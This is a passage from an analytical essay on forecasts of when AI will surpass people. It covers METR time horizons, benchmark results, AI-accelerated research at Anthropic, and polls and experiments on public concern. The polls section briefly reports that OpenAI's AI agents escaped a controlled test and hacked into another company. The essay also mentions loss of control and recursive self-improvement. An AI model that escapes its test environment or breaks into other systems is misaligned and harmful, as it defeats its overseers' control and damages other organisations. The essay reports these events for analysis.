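The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording, and *Introducing LEAP* uses the new version. The institute defended the design, arguing that a prediction about a vote can be checked, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also said the error does not affect the white paper's main findings, and titotal agreed that the rest of the work remains valid. A second critic, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that even the "slow" scenario has household robots making coffee and unloading dishwashers by the end of 2030. Someone who expected less had no suitable option, and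 might have rated the faster scenarios too highly because even the slowest one looked ambitious.

### Metaculus

Metaculus asks about two kinds of general AI. As Alexander describes them, for the easier question the AI must pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. For the harder one, it must give expert-level answers on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the AI to pass a Turing test.

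According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus community's median forecast put AGI about 50 years away in 2020, but by February 2026 the median was 2033. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the harder version of the question and August 2028 for the easier one. A crowd that includes many proven forecasters has moved its date almost 40 years earlier in six years, so its 2020 estimate or its current one must be very wrong.

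The AI Futures Project also moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again. It then called its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", a title listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

Alexander cites an analysis of Metaculus's record on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by a score difference of 1.25 on all questions and 0.88 on those about AI. So Metaculus users know something about AI, though apparently less than about other subjects, unless the AI questions were harder. Most such questions resolve within a few years, so success on them is only indirect evidence about the 2032 forecast.

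### Questions that resolve soon

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is the best recent test of short-range forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted the state of AI at the end of the year.

| What they predicted | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
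| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

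These forecasts were good, especially for mathematics, where the score rose twentyfold. Later respondents had an advantage there, because a new OpenAI model raised the score to 24% while the survey was still open. The largest errors on AI itself were underestimates, even though half of the respondents expected machines to do every task by 2030. They most overestimated how much the public would worry.

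The panel's forecasters may have made a similar mistake in 2026. Experts and superforecasters expected an 80% time horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed and more than seven months before the year ended.

Simon and Good expected AI to advance faster than it did, while recent forecasters have more often underestimated its progress. The recent errors don't justify moving every date earlier, because they mostly concern test scores over one or two years. Simon and Good were predicting the replacement of human ability as a whole, and people who judge by test scores may overestimate how close AI is to that.

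Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so accuracy over one year did not show whose long-range date to trust. One reason Epoch AI gives is that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree less about future test scores than about what a high score means for human-level AI.

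The most useful questions are ones that people disagree on and that resolve within a few years. One example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about eight-hour software tasks. The panel's three groups gave dates from 2028 to 2037, so the result will favour at least one group over another well before anyone can check a forecast of 2050. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI carries out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A sceptic who thinks test scores mean little should expect this not to happen, and can put a probability on it now.

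## What measured progress says about the date

A new AI result should change someone's date only if it was more likely on one view of the future than on another. Suppose Tomas gives AI an even chance of outperforming people at all desk work by 2035. He then hears that an AI has completed a month-long software project without help. Suppose he thinks this was 80% likely to have happened by now if AI will meet the 2035 date, and 40% likely if it won't. His odds for 2035 should then double from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises his probability from 50% to about 67%.

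The most commonly cited measurements come from software, mathematics and AI research, so they are better evidence about when AI will surpass people at desk work than about when it will surpass them across a range of work that includes plumbing and nursing.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model with suitable tools then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which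 that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and a model with that horizon usually finishes them much sooner. Its even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, and its chance on any particular task may be higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take experts 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

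In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and it has since added newer models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
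| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent values by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon is longer here than the 2 hours 17 minutes above because METR changed the tasks.

The horizon's measured growth rate depends on the starting year and the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on METR's old tasks and 89 on the new ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. Over a year, the horizon grows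 by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

The measurement for any one model is also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour about a year earlier. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months if Opus 4.6's was 5 hours, or about every two months if it was 66 hours.

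The trend across many models is more certain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is about 1.2 doublings, or five months' progress at a four-month doubling time, so an error in the present level affects a forecast less than an error in the growth rate. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, a possible bias that remains untested.

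A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of that easy range lies between the time horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth between those models may have required little improvement in ability. The growth from 1 hour to 12 over the following year was above that range, so it needs another explanation.

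METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for this table. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from a 50% horizon of 16 hours is

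log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

and from the same model's 80% horizon, about 3.1 hours, it is

log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 5.8

METR publishes no 95% horizon, but the shape of its curve gives a rough one. On that curve, the odds of success rise by a fixed power as tasks get shorter. The two published points imply that, for a task of *t* hours,

odds of success ≈ (16 ÷ *t*)^0.845

The model succeeds 95% of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1, on tasks of about half an hour. The dates below count from March 2026, when METR evaluated the model.

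| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months: May 2027 | 24 months: March 2028 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | 23 months: February 2028 | 40 months: July 2029 |
| 95% | About half an hour | 8.4 | 34 months: January 2029 | 59 months: February 2031 |

With a four-month doubling time, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by about nine months. Slowing the doubling time to seven months, with the standard still at 50%, delays it by ten months. The reliability standard therefore matters about as much as the growth rate, though people argue about it far less. A firm that hands over month-long projects at 50% reliability has to identify and redo the half that fail.

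Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR originally expected a 50% horizon of one month between late 2028 and early 2031. Both dates in the first row are earlier than that, so anyone who relied on the original forecast should expect an earlier date. However, the starting value of 16 hours is the point at which METR's warning begins to apply.

A month-long horizon in software would not mean that AI could do a month of anyone's job. METR points out that its contractors start each task with little background, like a new employee, while an experienced engineer who knows the project may finish far sooner. Its tasks are also cleaner than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin, who thinks the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers, lists features that METR's paper acknowledges. A computer can score every task, no task involves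 other people or AI agents, resources are seldom short, and a mistake rarely does lasting harm. Witkin also objects that the group of people who set the human times was small and unrepresentative.

His criticism is right about the level, but it does not explain away the trend, because the tasks were just as artificial when models failed them. A better question is whether other kinds of work are improving at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas that included self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends but very different levels, on less robust data, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundred times shorter than in software, that occupation is

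log₂(100) ≈ 6.6

doublings behind, which is 27 months at the faster rate and 47 at the slower one. A definition of the crossover that requires every occupation has to wait for the slowest.

### Full marks on a test

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, so models can still be compared after a particular test becomes too easy for them. On Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024, it has risen by an average of about 14 points a year. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This fits the four-month estimate but does not independently confirm it,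 because the rule comes from METR's own results.

AI models have reached the limits of individual tests much faster. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

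ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. On 3 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

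The first set-up allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and by that measure AI still falls well short of people. The second is closer to the definition of feasible in Grace's surveys, since a company that wanted to automate a job would use whatever software worked best. Either score is evidence against Gary Marcus's long-standing claim that language models cannot cope with unfamiliar situations. Both scores are also compatible with his complaint that the models are unreliable outside tests, because a game has definite rules and signals when the player has won.

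AI's progress in mathematics has since gone beyond tests. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. If mathematicians confirm that the formal statement is the right one, AI will have helped to settle a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. This should make anyone's date for AI that surpasses people at mathematics substantially earlier. It should have less effect on their date for AI that surpasses people at everything, because computers can check the results of few other kinds of work.

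A full score on a test does not mark the point when AI exceeds human intelligence, because the test can include only problems with known or checkable answers, and because a score of 100% cannot show how much more a model could do. OpenAI has proposed a measure without such a ceiling. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the company published the perplexity of its models over time, which indicates how well they predict text before any further training. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and it can keep falling after models get full scores on the tests. But nobody knows what perplexity a model would need to run a hospital ward or argue a case in court.

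### How much AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolating from past doubling times assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. That assumption is wrong if AI makes AI research faster, so the companies' own use of AI is important evidence about the date.

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made those ratings. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive.

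None of these figures measures how fast the models improve. If an engineer spends half the week writing code and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole week's work takes

½ + (½ ÷ 10) = 0.55

of a week, so the engineer is only 1.8 times as fast. Even free, instant code would only double the pace, unless the engineer could find a way to use more code and less of everything else. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled this bottleneck, but he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

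In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic treats two years' progress in one year as a warning threshold, and plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place when it is reached. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the report's private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may plausibly have crossed the threshold.

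METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside check so far. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no significant bottleneck that would stop further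 acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, and critics see this dependence as a weakness in an outside check.

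Zvi accepts METR's conclusion but concedes, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the released models alone could show a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump when the large Mythos models appeared, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to more spending and other inputs. Training compute is only one of those inputs, so their analysis and METR's could both be right about what they measured.

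The researchers' median date for the crossover in Grace's 2023 survey was 2047, which is 21 years from 2026. At twice the pace, those 21 years of progress would take ten and a half, and the date would move to 2037. A smaller shift is easier to justify, because METR's estimate covers one company and well-specified tests, and the researchers may have already allowed for some acceleration. A larger shift would require the pace to keep rising, which METR thinks might happen. Zvi describes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* how several forecasters brought their dates forward after reading METR's report.

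### Results on real tasks

The best evidence for later dates also comes from AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own researchers give it. From this data, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

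Part of this gap may come from how people time the tasks. METR's contractors take longer than specialists who know the project, perhaps up to ten times longer, so a task that counts as 16 minutes inside OpenAI might count as more than two hours on METR's scale. That would still leave a roughly threefold gap.

Even taken at face value, the gap delays a date without ruling it out. From 16 minutes in October 2026 to a month of real work is

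log₂(167 × 60 ÷ 16) ≈ 9.3

doublings. That takes 37 months at the faster rate and 65 at the slower one, which puts a month of real research work at 80% reliability in November 2029 or March 2032. Naam accepts that exponential growth can make up a gap of this size. His more serious point is that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, both dates are too early.

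Four months is a short period, and researchers choose which tasks to give the models. As models improve, they may assign harder problems that would take a person just as long, and the success rate would stay flat even though the models had got better. The data would be more informative if a company set aside a fixed sample of real tasks and tested each new model on it.

METR found a similar weakness by a different method in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding success,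 which is easy when a computer can check the answer but hard for questions like which line of research to pursue. Sayash Kapoor, who has long expected slow adoption, said the results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

This evidence limits what we can conclude from METR's finding about Anthropic. AI may double the speed of research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose which experiments to run. Whether research can keep speeding up depends on how soon AI can choose experiments well, and the public evidence so far suggests that it chooses them badly.

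### Businesses, chips and power

Businesses are adopting AI more slowly than its test scores are rising. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan summarised in September, found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%.

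Revenue has grown much faster than the number of users. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A minority of customers are evidently paying much more. Adoption mostly affects when jobs will change.

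Limits on chips and electricity could slow the technology itself. *Tom's Hardware* reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of what the United States now produces in a year. Epoch AI lists the largest working AI data centre at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each further tenfold increase in computing would need ten times as much electricity or much more efficient chips, and new power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

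*AI 2027* credits better algorithms with half of AI progress. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate but computing power stopped growing, a four-month doubling time would become eight months, and the 80% horizon would take 46 months instead of 23 to reach a month of work. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computers to test new algorithms.

A milder slowdown could come sooner. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent growth, about tenfold a year, partly to reinforcement learning, the training by reward described above. Companies could multiply their spending on it while it was a small part of the total, but once it takes up a large share, that spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The essay therefore predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, but still gives a median of three years to AGI. Anthropic's scores have not shown this slowdown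 so far.

### Results that would change the date

| Future observation | Effect on the date | View it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes 80% of month-long software projects by early 2028 | Earlier | That the crossover is too distant to matter now |
| By the end of 2027, AI still fails more than a fifth of real half-hour tasks inside AI companies | Later | That the crossover is near |
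| Outside researchers repeatedly find AI's choice of experiments as useful as an expert's | Much earlier for desk work | That language models lack an essential ingredient |
| Anthropic's progress returns to its pace before October 2025, with AI still writing most of its code | Later | That AI research will soon feed on itself |
| Investment in data centres stops growing but AI keeps improving as fast as before | Earlier | That chips and power will soon hold AI back |
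| A robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks in ordinary homes | Earlier, if the definition includes physical work | That machines able to do every job are many decades away |
| Another mathematics test reaches 100% | Almost none | None, since both sides now expect it |

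## Whether a nearer date makes people more concerned

Many people who warn about AI publish early dates because they expect a near danger to get more attention than a distant one. Many who dismiss the warnings say the danger is too far off to worry about. Both groups assume that people set the subject aside because it seems distant. If they are right, hearing an earlier date should make people more worried and more willing to support action. Researchers have tested this in experiments, and the events of summer 2026 provided a rougher test.

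### Why distance might matter

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or effect on oneself. According to construal level theory in social psychology, people think about remote events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. A family planning next year's holiday thinks about rest and sunshine, but a week before leaving it thinks about passports and who will feed the cat. Similarly, someone who reads that AI will replace workers in 2060 may think about the future of work in general, but if the date is 2028, they may think about how they would pay their mortgage.

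An earlier date should therefore make the danger more vivid. But thinking concretely about a policy also brings its drawbacks to mind. Someone who considers a retraining programme in detail may notice the taxes that pay for it and doubt that a fifty-year-old accountant wants to learn to install boilers. So the theory does not predict whether a nearer danger makes people more likely to support a policy.

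Climate researchers have spent longer studying whether people worry more about a threat that seems closer. In surveys, people who feel that climate change is close tend to worry about it more, but worry may also make it feel close. To test whether closeness causes concern, experimenters have described effects that are near in time or in participants' own region, with mixed results. Even a message that raises concern may lead people to protect themselves rather than support climate policy. For example, a homeowner who learns that the local river will flood may buy a pump and still oppose a carbon tax.

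### Three dates for the loss of jobs

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test for AI in March 2024, with 2,440 American adults. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts predicted machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group received no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, and said how much they worried about losing work. They also rated several policies, including limits on automation.

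UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast that AI will take jobs, those people were modestly more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

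Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a forecast of imminent upheaval. Disbelief could easily cancel the effect of a near date. For example, a reader who thinks the 2060 forecast has a 60% chance of being right and the 2026 forecast a 10% chance has more reason to worry about 2060, unless losing a job in two years seems more than six times as bad as losing one in 36.

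Chance could also explain the result. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.11

standard deviations. That is 0.11 points on a five-point scale if people's answers typically differ from the average by about a point. Suppose all three texts raised worry by 0.10 points. Each would have about a 40% chance of producing a significant result, so one success in three is roughly what to expect. A date that raised worry by a quarter of a point, similar to the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines on how capable of catastrophe people thought AI was, would almost certainly have shown up. An effect of 0.05 would probably have gone unnoticed.

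The texts also barely changed people's estimates of when machines would take jobs, and Menon and Zhang call such beliefs "stubborn". Few participants seem to have adopted the date they read, so the experiment shows that reading an earlier date has little effect on concern, but it doesn't show whether believing one would. The early dates may also not have been new to some participants. In 2023 the median American in the AIMS survey guessed that human-level AI was five years away, which is slightly earlier than a forecast of 2030.

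The experiment's main limitation is that it was about job loss. UC Merced's press release refers to an "AI-takeover timeline", but none of the texts was about people losing control of AI, and a date might affect that fear differently. Someone who was 45 in 2024 will be 81 in 2060 and has little personal reason to fear unemployment then, but an AI that escaped human control could harm people of any age. Most people can imagine losing a job, but far fewer can imagine losing control of a machine, so a near date may also do less to make that danger concrete.

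### Earlier experiments on automation

Zhang had found something similar before chatbots became popular. In three experiments, she told Americans about the threat automation poses to jobs. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that this did not reduce opposition to globalisation or increase support for policies that prepare workers for new technology. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that participants still opposed trade and immigration after seeing evidence that automation was a much greater threat to jobs. The information did correct participants' views of that threat, so disbelief cannot fully explain why their policy views stayed the same. Ladreit likewise found in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* that a story about automation did not increase Americans' support for government intervention, partly because of their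 ideas about what is fair.

Other researchers have found an effect on politics. The economists Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh surveyed about 4,300 American workers and told some of them how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. Their column *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (reposted on Naked Capitalism, 2023) reports that fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Most of the effect came from workers who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought.

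This may partly explain why the studies' results differ. If 30% of a sample get worse news than they expected, and each of them moves by 0.3 points, the average moves by only 0.09 points. An experiment of Menon and Zhang's size would miss a change that small more often than not.

People's political views can also change without any increase in fear. *Rage Against the Machine?*, a preregistered experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, tested the effect of using generative AI. People who tried it felt no more at risk than those who didn't and liked the technology better, but they also gave more support to progressive social policy. They seem to have been thinking more about other people than about themselves.

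Beliefs about what AI will do may matter more than beliefs about when it will arrive. In a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that people's beliefs about who wins and loses from AI predicted whether they preferred policies that delay job loss or policies that help workers adapt. Experts' economic forecasts also differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive (Karger and Kuusela, 2026).

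### The same people nine months later

When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeated its question about AI's importance in 2040, the average answer among members of the public who responded both times rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. On the panel's scale, devised by Nate Silver, level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Over roughly the same period, the longest time horizon METR had measured for an AI model rose from about three and a half hours to at least 16. Either most of the public did not hear about this progress or it did not change their minds.

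The scale measures how important people expect AI to be, not how much they worry about it. Another of the panel's questions comes closer to measuring worry by asking about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years. Superforecasters expect faster progress on software tasks than the public does, yet 69.8% of them expect the effect to be positive, against 42.0% of the public. This does not fit the idea that people who expect AI sooner fear it more, but superforecasters differ from the public in many other ways, so it does not show that expecting AI sooner makes people less worried.

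### Polls after the incidents and warnings

In summer 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the company heads called for a slowdown. Polls followed within days. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports one by Public First for *Politico*, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports one by YouGov, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports one by Reuters/Ipsos.

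The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*.

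| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| Politico/Public First | Same poll | Whether to pause AI development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 US adults | Whether AI will harm people, and what to do about it | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people; very few want to stop it completely |
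| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 US adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September; US adults | Which of four options AI companies should follow | 30% stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | Before the November midterm elections; US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
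| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October; 2,545 US adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Depending on the poll, between 48% and 77% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down, pause or stop. Differences in the questions could explain much of this range. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% favoured slowing down, which is 81% of the 68% who gave an opinion. The rest were unsure or did not answer. Public First asked about a pause, which is more drastic than slowing down, and offered nothing milder. Quinnipiac offered a milder option, and most of those who wanted slower development chose it.

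Polls about extinction agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, more than double the 33% in the ABC poll. But only 38% told Quinnipiac they were *very* concerned, and 37% told Public First that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain. More than a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and perhaps another third are uneasy.

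Concern about AI was already high in 2023. In July of that year, three years before the hacking incident, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). About three in four thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The think tank behind that poll favours a cautious approach to AI. In May 2023, 54% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll chose AI threatening humanity over AI helping it, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). That figure isn't directly comparable with the 73% from 2026, when people said how concerned they were about a possible threat.

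Questions that pollsters have repeated are a better guide to change, and most of the changes are small. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

and the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, although the hacking incident and the September warnings had happened in between.

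Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a clearer increase, with 66% wanting more regulation of AI in October, up six points from December 2025. But concern had been growing before the summer. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years.

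### Worry and priority

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. These figures don't show which of the two goals Americans would prioritize.

In the ABC poll, the share of people who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% for greater inequality. Extinction came last, at 33%. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

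People also weigh AI against issues unrelated to technology. Navigator Research reports that more Americans now want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though it still ranks behind inflation and the economy. The strictest test is to ask people to name the country's most important problem without suggesting any answers. At the end of 2025, only about 0.6% named technology, though that share may have risen since. A few months earlier, 49% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll had expected expert-level AI within two years. If distance in time were the main reason people neglect AI, far more of them should have named it.

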